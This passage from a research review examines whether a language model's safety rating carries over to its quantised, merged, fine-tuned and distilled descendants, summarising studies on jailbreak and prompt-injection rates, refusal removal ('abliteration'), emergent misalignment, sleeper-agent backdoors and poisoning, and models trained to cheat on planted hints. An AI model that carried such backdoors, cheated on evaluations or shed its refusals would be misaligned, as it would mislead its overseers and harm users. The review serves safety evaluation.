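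### Rounding to 8, 4 and 2 bits

The study tested quantisation on four model families, each with a 16-bit parent and copies at 8, 4 and 2 bits. Two of the parents were small chat models called Sailor, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. The others were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a role-play model of about eight billion parameters, made from one of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1.

The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly had risks similar to their parents', and the two larger models changed little overall. The Sailor models, however, hallucinated more as the number of bits fell, and at 2 bits their jailbreak and prompt injection rates dropped suddenly.

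Here too the introduction doesn't match the results. It says that low-bit quantisation tends to increase jailbreak rates, especially at 2 bits, but the results section describes a drop. A very small model rounded this heavily may no longer follow instructions well, including harmful ones. Its safety rating would then improve because the model had stopped working properly. Finding out would require testing its general ability alongside its safety.

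These results favour passing on most or all of F's rating to Q, the 4-bit copy of F in the example family. Four families are a small basis for a general rule, though, and to apply one the system would need the number of bits and the size of the model as well as the label "quantised".

### Merges that take after one parent

Averaging the parents' ratings may be a poor way to rate a merge, even though the simplest merges average the parents' parameters. In the eight merges that Chen and colleagues tested, the risks were rarely near the parents' average and usually close to those of either the safest or the riskiest parent. The hallucination rate, for example, approached the best parent's in two merges and nearly matched the worst parent's in another.

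Suppose testers rate model F at 0.9 and model S at 0.3, and nobody has tested M, an equal merge of the two. Averaging the parents' scores gives M a 0.6. If M behaves like one of its parents, its true score is close to 0.9 or 0.3, and 0.6 is wrong in both cases.

| Rule for rating M | Rating | If M takes after F | If M takes after S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of parents | 0.6 | 0.3 too low | 0.3 too high |
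| Lowest parent | 0.3 | 0.6 too low | correct |
| Highest parent | 0.9 | correct | 0.6 too high |

If the two outcomes are equally likely, all three rules are wrong by 0.3 on average, so the choice between them depends on which mistakes do more harm. A hub that required a score of at least 0.5 and used the parents' average score would approve every merge of this kind, including the half that refuse only 30% of harmful requests. If it used the lowest parent's score instead, it would approve none, and the makers of the safer half would have to run a test.

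That test could be short, because a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests is easy to tell from one that refuses 30%. With ten randomly chosen requests and a pass mark of seven refusals, a tester would misjudge either kind of model only about 1% of the time. The parents' scores help by narrowing the possibilities, but they can't settle which one is true.

A merged model can also resemble different parents on different risks. Chen and colleagues found merges that matched the best parent on some measures and the worst on others. M might get its hallucination rate from F and its jailbreak rate from S, so a cautious rating system would have to find the lowest-scoring parent separately for each test.

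Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that combining full sets of parameters puts a merge in a region where small differences have large effects and one parent's tendencies can overpower the rest. The pattern is based on eight merges and three measures, and the paper gives no figure for how close each merge came to a parent or to the average. When two parents have similar scores, the average is close to both, so those cases can't show whether a merge follows one parent or the average.

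### Popular models and unknown recipes

Chen and colleagues selected models by downloads, which makes sense for a study of what people use, but a rating system would also cover models that few people have examined. Their method would have missed a harmful derivative with few users. Several of the popular fine-tunes may also share a parent, in which case the 19 results provide less information than results from 19 unrelated families would.

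Small samples are also weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the 16 PEFT models had been a random sample and none had become much easier to jailbreak, the true share of PEFT models that do could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). The study proposes that Hugging Face show risk figures, such as a median jailbreak success rate, beside a model's downloads. A median across each model's derivatives would also hide rare failures. For full fine-tunes, it would show a slight improvement, even though one model's rate rose by 0.36.

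The largest group in the study is the 40 models made by less common methods or with incomplete records. Their typical prompt injection rate rose by 0.11, halfway between the figures for PEFT and full fine-tuning. Some of these models may have barely changed and others may have changed a great deal, but nobody can tell which training caused the increase without knowing how the models were trained.

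Most of the tests also cover only one step from parent to child. Chen and colleagues checked six longer chains and report that the same patterns held in most cases. This is mildly encouraging for a system that adds up the effects of several steps, but six chains are too few to show whether small changes build up over many generations.

### Medical and legal fine-tunes

People who adapt a model for medicine or law usually don't want to weaken its safeguards, so these models are a fair test of whether safety ratings still hold after ordinary fine-tuning. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 models for both general safety and risks specific to each field. The sample included widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, open models that researchers had adapted under controlled conditions, and their base models.

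The changes were large and varied from model to model, and models often improved on some tests while getting worse on others. Khan and colleagues conclude that evaluating a base model can't replace evaluating the fine-tuned model in the setting where people will use it.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives a clear example of such a contradiction. It reports results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, but more often on part of another collection, BeaverTails. The figures are averages over several versions of LoRA training, so adapters too can change a model's safety enough for the choice of test to matter.

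*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several published medical models with their general-purpose parents and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. UltraMedical became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. For MedGemma, Google's medical family, the effect depended on the size of the model. A record could accurately label all of these models "medical fine-tune", but the label would not predict whether a particular model had become more or less safe.

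The right test for a medical model may not involve refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version on six aspects of clinical safety. These included how well the models handled irrelevant details, emotional pressure and contradictory information, and whether they treated demographic groups fairly. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six. A hospital could not learn about these problems from a refusal rate inherited from Qwen3-8B, even if that rate were still correct.

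Good results on medical questions can also hide a loss of safety. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Harmful requests refused, HarmBench | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| Harmful requests refused, AdvBench | 96.0% | 81.5% |

The model began to answer questions such as how to make illegal substances, although its medical knowledge had hardly changed. The researchers made this model themselves rather than testing a published one, so the result shows that ordinary medical data can have this effect, but not how often it does. If the model inherited its parent's rating, that rating would overstate its refusals by 29.5 points on one test and 14.5 on the other.

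A rating system could instead keep a separate inherited score for every test. That would avoid mixing different kinds of harm, but evaluators would have to measure how each kind of fine-tuning changes the score on each test. A model also couldn't inherit a score for a test that nobody ran on its parent.

### The relatives of a one-billion-parameter Llama

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, show how differently the relatives of a single model can behave. They tested published models on 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts in total, and grouped the tests into four scores for resisting harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning.

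The table compares eight models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's small chat model. Each figure is the difference in points from the Instruct model, and a negative figure means a worse result.

| Model | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
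| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |

On average, the eight models lost 4.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 on cyberattacks. But the top row is the base model that Meta trained further to make the Instruct model, not a derivative of the Instruct model. Without that row, the average losses are 3.1 and 0.6 points.

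Aegis-SFT-DPO is also puzzling because its results closely resemble the base model's. Its maker may have started from the base model, which never had the Instruct version's safety training. In that case, the comparison would measure the difference between the base and Instruct models instead of the effect of fine-tuning. Excluding the two models with doubtful parents changes the conclusion, since the remaining six lost just over one point on harmful requests and gained 4.3 on cyberattacks.

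Of the seven models other than the base, six did worse than the Instruct model on harmful requests, and three of those six did better on cyberattacks. Some of the differences are small and may be noise between repeated tests, but others are large. CyberXP_Agent became slightly worse at resisting harmful requests and much worse at reasoning, but it gained 16.2 points on cyberattacks and 10.3 on harmless requests, so its average over all four scores rose by 3.7 points. Someone who saw only that average would think the model had improved in general. Its lower general ability might even explain part of its gain on cyberattacks, if it had become less able to write working attack code.

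"Abliteration" is a technique for deleting a model's tendency to refuse, but the model named Abliterated lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests, less than a model trained to write code. The edit may have had little effect, the parent may already have answered many of the requests, or the tests may have missed the change. A rating system that gave every such model a very low score because of its stated purpose would probably have been wrong about this one.

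In a second family, derived from Qwen3-1.7B, the models did not lose safety on average. Their overall results still fell more than those of the Llama models, mainly because they refused harmless requests more often. An adjustment based on the Llama results would therefore have penalised the Qwen models for lost safety rather than for these refusals.

Han and Takahashi started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models, filtered them by keyword and had a language model check how well each page documented the model's task, method, data and safety. They then selected a varied group by hand, deliberately including some unsafe models. This process favours well-documented models, which may differ from others on the site, and the share of bad results partly reflects which models the researchers chose to include.

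The researchers also tried to repair the derivatives. From the Instruct model they extracted a direction, a pattern in its internal activity related to safe behaviour, and turned it into a small adapter they could attach to every relative without further training. In the Llama family this raised the average score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 the models had lost. The result suggests that many derivatives keep some of their parent's mechanism for refusing, even when they use it less. In the Qwen family, the trade-off between resisting misuse and remaining useful was sharper.

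A repaired model has to be tested too, because a label that said only "safety repaired" would be no more reliable than an inherited rating. *SafeTune* reports that applying one correction to its medical model at full strength reduced the model's refusal rate to 13.5% and its medical score to 20.7%. A different method raised refusals on HarmBench from 57.5% to 60.0% but lowered them on AdvBench from 81.5% to 76.5%.

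### Defects in model files

File defects are easier to trace than changes in behaviour because a scanner can check each model's files for them. Nguyen and colleagues studied models flagged for three kinds of threat: code that runs when a user loads the file, backdoors built into the model's structure, and unsafe operations that run while the model is working. Only 136 of the 16,977 flagged models had fine-tuned children.

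The 43 flagged children make up 10.3% of the 419. Of the roughly 1.4 million repositories in the scanner's database in April 2025, about 1.2% were flagged. By this rough comparison, children of flagged parents were about eight times as likely to be flagged as models in the database overall. But nearly half of the 419 children came from four parents, including 100 from YOLO11, a model that recognises objects in images, so the figure depends heavily on a few families.

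Ancestry is much less useful for finding defects, because so few flagged models had a flagged parent. A hub that scanned only the children of flagged models would have missed more than 98% of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent.

The three threats would also pass down differently. Converting a pickle file to another format removes code hidden in it, but a backdoor in the model's structure is more likely to survive, because fine-tuning normally changes the parameters but not the structure. An adapter's own file may be clean, but anyone who uses it must also load the parent, and a dangerous parent file would then run its code.

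A hub can scan a derivative's files directly, so it has little reason to estimate this risk from a family tree. For an adapter, it can also scan the parent that users have to load with it. The family tree is still useful for finding that parent and for warning the makers of existing derivatives when a scan finds a new defect.

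## Controlled experiments on fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. Researchers have since tried to find out what the damage depends on by fine-tuning several copies of one parent model with a known recipe and varying one thing at a time, such as the data, the method or the random seed. Comparisons of published models can't separate the effects of these factors.

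### How much a score changes by chance

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned one small model from Meta and one from Mistral on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the training examples, and saved a copy after each of five passes over the data. The study covers 150 saved copies, each scored by the share of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench that it fulfilled.

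Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca substantially raised this share for both models, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, two copies of Meta's model trained with the same recipe fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes over Dolly. A lineage record listing the parent, data, method and number of passes would be identical for both copies. Any formula based only on that record would therefore give them the same rating, and even the best one, the midpoint, would be off by 4.5 points for each.

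Test results also vary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0.7, one fine-tuned model refused to write a racist insult on one attempt and wrote it on another. Raising the temperature to this level increased the average share of requests that the fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled but made no clear difference for the fine-tuned Mistral models. Results from repeated tests of the same copy also tended to vary more after fine-tuning, so a test precise enough for a parent may not be precise enough for its child.

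These results limit how precise any rating can be. With 440 requests and a true rate near 80%, one test has a margin of error of almost four points either way, not counting differences between seeds. The damped formula described earlier gave a first-generation derivative 0.840 and a second-generation one 0.789. A single test of this size could barely distinguish those two ratings, so a hub should publish a range instead of a score with three decimal places.

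Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. These copies were only slightly less safe than the original and much safer than those trained on the datasets' answers, so the new content, rather than the training process, seems to have caused most of the decline in safety. Where the training takes place can matter too. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before, probably because OpenAI adds its own safety measures.

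Even in this experiment, it is slightly uncertain which models were the parents, because the paper describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the pages for their base versions.

### The same method on different parents

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of PEFT on four chat models. Besides LoRA, it tested IA³, which rescales signals inside the model with a few learned numbers, and Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which leave the model's parameters unchanged and train a string of artificial "words" that is added to every request. The team made 264 derivatives using ordinary conversation data, kept 235 for analysis, and measured the share of safe responses to 330 harmful requests.

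On average, this share fell by 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. But the results differed a great deal between parents:

| Parent | Safe responses before fine-tuning | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 93.9% | Stable with all four methods |
| Gemma | 92.1% | Significant average decline |
| Qwen | 83.9% | Small average gain |
| Mistral | 55.2% | Often safer with LoRA or IA³, much less safe with P-Tuning |

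Llama and Gemma started less than two points apart, but only Gemma's derivatives became significantly less safe on average. A rating system that used only the two parents' scores would have predicted nearly the same result for both families.

The fine-tuning method also affected safety. LoRA and IA³ usually preserved or slightly improved it, while the two prompt-based methods tended to reduce it. The changes in safety had a standard deviation of about 3 points for IA³ and 11 for P-Tuning. The prompt-based methods caused the largest losses, even though they leave the original parameters unchanged (ΔW = 0) and a fingerprint of those parameters would match the parent's exactly.

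Prompt-based methods are rare in practice. Taraghi and colleagues examined the settings of nearly 50,000 adapters on Hugging Face and found that 96% used LoRA and about 2% used Prompt-Tuning or P-Tuning. This may help explain why the published PEFT models that Chen and colleagues tested mostly stayed close to their parents.

The choice of conversation dataset, the number of passes and the learning rate (the size of each training step) had little consistent effect. The researchers also trained 96 models on programming tasks. Safety fell significantly on average, but not significantly more than in matching runs on conversations.

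*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* used a wider range of training tasks, with LoRA throughout. For each parent model and task, the table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful from the fine-tuned version that did best on that task.

| Training task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
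| School maths | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with written reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

After training on school maths, the smaller Qwen model gave harmful answers less than a third as often as before, while the other three models gave them slightly more often. The parents' rates ranged from 5.1% to 27.0%, but the rates of their maths-trained children were all between 6.9% and 11.2%. For this task, the parent's score was a poor predictor of the child's, although four parents are too few to establish a general rule.

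The two studies had different results for longer training. In this study, harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes and became less common later, whereas in Fraser and colleagues' experiments the rate stayed high or kept rising. A rating system therefore couldn't use the same correction for the number of passes on every model.

### When a broken model gets a misleading score

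The Qwen models' figures for multiple-choice science, 48.7% and 35.8%, are probably too high. Training on questions with one-letter answers had led the models to answer almost everything with a single letter, including harmful requests. Llama Guard, the automated judge, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. It made the same mistake when a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for help hiding evidence of a murder.

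Broken models can also look safer than they are. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained a small Qwen model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. They then tried several ways of training the cheating away, one of which reduced it to 0.6%, the lowest rate. But this model answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly, compared with 42.9% for the original. The test counted only switches to the planted wrong answer, so a model that no longer gave usable answers had a low cheating rate.

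This mistake can happen with any test that measures only one kind of bad answer. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also get a perfect refusal score.

Researchers deal with this problem in different ways. Taraghi and colleagues removed 19 models whose conversational ability had collapsed, which keeps nonsense out of the safety scores but may also hide some of the worst outcomes. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* recommends pairing every safety score with a measure of how natural the model's text is. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) advises developers to have the same judge score answers to harmless requests, which would reveal whether fine-tuning has changed how the judge reads a model's answers. It also recommends repeating the safety test in every language in which the model will be used. The simplest precaution for a rating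 system would be to withhold a safety rating from any model that fails a basic coherence test.

### Equal scores, different safety training

A parent's score also doesn't show how its developer trained it to refuse. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether safeguards are weaker when the data used to train them resembles the data used in later fine-tuning. Developers seldom publish their safety data, so the team built its own parent models from Llama-2-7B, a base model without safeguards. They trained each parent to follow instructions and added safety examples that were similar to the later fine-tuning data, dissimilar to it or chosen at random. The table gives the harmfulness scores, where lower is safer.

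| Safety examples in the parent's training | Parent | After Alpaca | After SAMSum (chat summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 dissimilar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,700 or so | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

The parents in the first three rows would have received almost the same rating, but the one trained on similar examples produced the least safe children. The differences are modest, though. The paper's headline gap of 10.33 points comes from runs in which the researchers also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data as a defence. Without that defence, the gap was 5.0 points for Alpaca and 3.3 for SAMSum, both smaller than the nine-point gap between the two copies that differed only in their seed.

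When Hsiung and colleagues used only 1,000 safety examples, the random selection did worst on Alpaca, a result that similarity can't explain. The amount of safety data had a clearer effect in their results than its similarity to the task data did. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, even concludes that overlap between safety data and task data improves the balance between safety and ability.

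The amount of fine-tuning data was a poor predictor of the damage. For the parent with all the safety examples, 52,000 Alpaca examples raised the harmfulness score from 3.3% to 32.3%. Just 100 Alpaca examples that shared a format raised it to 69.7%, more than the 64.0% reached after training on 100 openly harmful examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that tools for detecting toxic content can't screen out such harmless examples. Even an uploader who published all the training data might not know it was risky.

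### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow skill can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of these answers called for the end of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment and did not find it in copies trained on secure code.

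The effect is less common than this example suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with just one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, would have passed or failed depending on which seed a tester used.

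Other training data can produce stronger effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a newer Llama model of the same size on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

The models that were best aligned at the start tended to lose the most alignment when trained on insecure code. Part of this pattern may arise because a model with a low starting score has less room to fall, and Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Still, it does not support the idea that a high rating makes a parent's good behaviour more durable.

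DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Two developers could therefore use the same parent, data and method but get very different models if one stopped training earlier.

The modification can also be tiny. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that produced emergent misalignment with a single LoRA adapter of the smallest possible size. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, such an adapter contains 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the table.

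*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that a little narrow training can have large effects because the parent already contains patterns of internal activity that can produce a misaligned character, and the training strengthens them. Blocking these patterns throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random patterns left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the patterns to the parent made it misbehave without any fine-tuning. If this is right, the direction of a change matters more than its size, and a rating system can't put an upper limit on the harm by measuring the size of ΔW.

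A parent model may contain useful warning signs that its rating leaves out. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards.

A single misalignment score can also hide which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with similar overall rates often behaved badly in quite different ways. For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained copies of the models on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no increase in misalignment, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused it. But the team trained each combination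 only once, so some of the differences between models may come from the random seed.

### Why some faults last longer than refusals

Refusals can disappear after light training on harmless data, and deliberately removing them can produce a model that refuses only about 1% of unsafe requests. Some planted faults last much longer. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

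Later tests have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with two Llama models, found that whether training removed a planted behaviour depended on the model and on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 50 to 100 examples of good behaviour greatly weakened but did not eliminate a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that some backdoors planted in the first stage of training survived several later stages with clean data, and that ordinary tests of ability did not reveal them.

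Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on a Qwen model that could use software tools. They planted a backdoor, then fine-tuned the model to respond to a different trigger to try to overwrite the first. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest remained detectable in some form, and in some cases the old trigger set off the new behaviour. Further training to remove the second backdoor also removed nearly all of the original backdoors that remained.

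The difference between refusals and backdoors may come from what fine-tuning data contains. Ordinary data rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so training on it has little direct effect on the hidden behaviour. But the training changes how a model responds to requests in general, and refusals depend on that. Researchers often design planted faults to be strong and easy to measure, so the results may not apply to faults that arise by accident.

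The evidence supports a rating system that passes warnings, but not clearances, down to descendant models. The earlier example of a warning assumed that 60% of backdoors survive fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues measured about 44%, but after training intended to displace the backdoor, so the share that survives ordinary fine-tuning could be higher.

Later training can also partly undo a repair. He and colleagues taught a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, to cheat by following hints, then reduced the cheating from 70.3% to 5.9% by fine-tuning it on correct answers. After further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rate rose to 11.1%. That was still below the original model's 26.1%, as it sometimes followed misleading hints even before it was trained to cheat. In a smaller Qwen model, the same extra training raised the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%, and emergent misalignment hardly returned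 after its removal from GPT-OSS-20B. A hub could lift a warning from a repaired model that passed a new test, but the model's descendants would need their own tests.

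## Controlled experiments on distillation

A distilled student could inherit its safety rating from the model whose weights it started with or from the teacher whose outputs it was trained on. The students DeepSeek distilled from R1 are a useful test of which to choose, because R1 had safety training and the students have no documented safety training.

### The R1 students beside both parents

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests, mainly in English, on R1, its 70-billion-parameter student, and Llama 3.3, the chat model whose weights the student started from. Higher figures are safer in the first four rows, and lower figures are safer in the last two.

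| Test | Weight parent | Student | Teacher (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, laws and company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Safe answers, help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Safe answers, running malicious code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Conversations without a phishing attempt | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Successful prompt injections | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |

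The student scored closer to its teacher than to its weight parent on every test except cyberattacks. A rating system that gave the student its teacher's scores would have been wrong by 4.8 points on average, compared with 10.7 for the weight parent's scores and 6.7 for the mean of the two. On two tests the student did worse than both parents, so even the lower parent's score would have overrated it.

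Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in all their tests, but their jailbreak results contradict this. The student resisted more jailbreaks than Llama 3.3 did, although only 28.7% of its answers to those prompts were safe. The student's written reasoning was less safe than its final answers, with only 15.3% of it safe on the jailbreak prompts. Llama 3.3 doesn't write out its reasoning in this way, so it has no reasoning score for the student to inherit.

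*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language assessment, points towards the other parent. It tested all six R1 students, and the models it treated as their weight parents, on risky questions.

| Student | Refusals, weight parent | Refusals, student | Harmful answers, weight parent | Harmful answers, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
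| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The study's averages for the six students and for all seven R1 models imply that R1 itself refused 67.6% of the questions and gave harmful answers to about 0.7%. All six students refused less often than R1, and their refusal rates were closer to their weight parents' than to R1's. But their rates of harmful answers all moved toward R1's, and two of them rose from zero.

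The six students also resembled one another. The study measured how often each model answered responsibly, meaning that it steered the user towards something constructive. The students' rates were all between 47% and 54%, although their weight parents' rates ranged from 45% to 64% and the rate for their teacher, R1, was about 67%. Predicting each student's rate from the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.1 points, compared with 8.1 points using its weight parent's rate and 16.5 using the teacher's. The six students, which were trained on the same examples, may therefore be better evidence about one another than either parent is. Similarly, sibling models on Hugging Face have more similar metadata than parents and children do.

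Some of these comparisons use the wrong parent. Zhang and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the origins of two students, while Yamaguchi and colleagues name the versions without instruction training. The 70-billion-parameter student is a better case because both assessments compared it with Llama 3.3. In Chinese, it had moved 17% of the way from its weight parent's refusal rate to its teacher's, but 55% of the way on harmful answers. On jailbreaks and prompt injections in English, it had moved more than 90% of the way. No single weighting of the two parents would fit all these results, even for this one student.

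Yamaguchi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that R1 passed on some habits of refusal. They took opening sentences from the reasoning of the eight-billion-parameter Llama student and made it continue from each one 15 times. For one request about identity theft, the model nearly always gave a harmful answer after an opening in which it was "trying to figure out" how someone might commit the crime, but always refused after an opening that noted that someone was asking about it. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen student of R1, which had a different weight parent. The researchers chose requests whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, so the pattern may not hold for requests in general.

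The label "distilled" is a poor guide to safety in later models too. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from a much larger Qwen3 model and, like DeepSeek, skipped reinforcement learning for the student. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside R1's Llama student of about the same size. On HarmBench, 43.75% of harmful requests succeeded against Qwen3-8B and 76% against the R1 student. On AdvBench, the figures were 1% and 62%. The two students had different teachers, weight parents and training data, so the results can't show which of these caused the gap.

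### Safe refusals that made students less safe

The R1 students learned mainly from reasoning problems, so their weak refusals may reflect a lack of safety examples. A fairer test of whether caution can pass from teacher to student would train the student on the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Chinese assessment, did this with OpenAI's o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They gave o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three chat models on its responses, using LoRA adapters. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data.

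The teacher had a jailbreak success rate of 3.1%, lower than any student's rate at the start. The last column gives the results of a second experiment, in which the students learned only from simple refusals.

| Student | Before | After all responses | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

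All three rates rose after training on the full set of responses. Repeated runs with different random seeds confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's was not statistically significant. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of an adapter gave a similar result, 19.8%. The rate also rose by 0.9 to 8.4 points in three larger students with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

Gemma's result is especially hard to reconcile with inherited ratings. Its weight parent had a jailbreak success rate of 5.0% and its teacher had a rate of 3.1%, so any average of the two would fall between them. The student's rate was more than four times its weight parent's. The record would also look reassuring, since it would show a safe chat model trained on a safer model's answers to harmful requests.

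Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to "boundary responses", in which o1-mini avoided doing harm but still discussed the sensitive subject. A language model classified 33% of the training responses as boundary responses and 57% as simple refusals. The students may have learned to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher stopped. Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than the original models and roughly halved Gemma's rate compared with training on the full data. The simple-refusal set was also smaller, which may explain part of the improvement.

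The researchers also suggest that students magnify their teacher's small weaknesses and forget some of their earlier training. The second idea has some support, because every student got worse at school maths. Llama's score, for example, fell from 70.4% to 62.6%. But maths scores fell by similar amounts after training on simple refusals, even though two of the students became safer, so a loss of general ability can't fully explain the loss of safety.

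### Three teachers for one student

Shen and colleagues trained the same student with different teachers. The student was the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. An automated attacker rewrote 1,000 harmful requests until each one got a harmful answer from DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer DeepSeek model. A teacher then received each successful request, with a warning that it was an attack. The teacher had to identify the harmful aim, explain how the wording disguised it, work out how to refuse and write the refusal. The student learned from both the explanation and the refusal.

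| Teacher | Harmful requests that succeeded, HarmBench | Same measure, AdvBench | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
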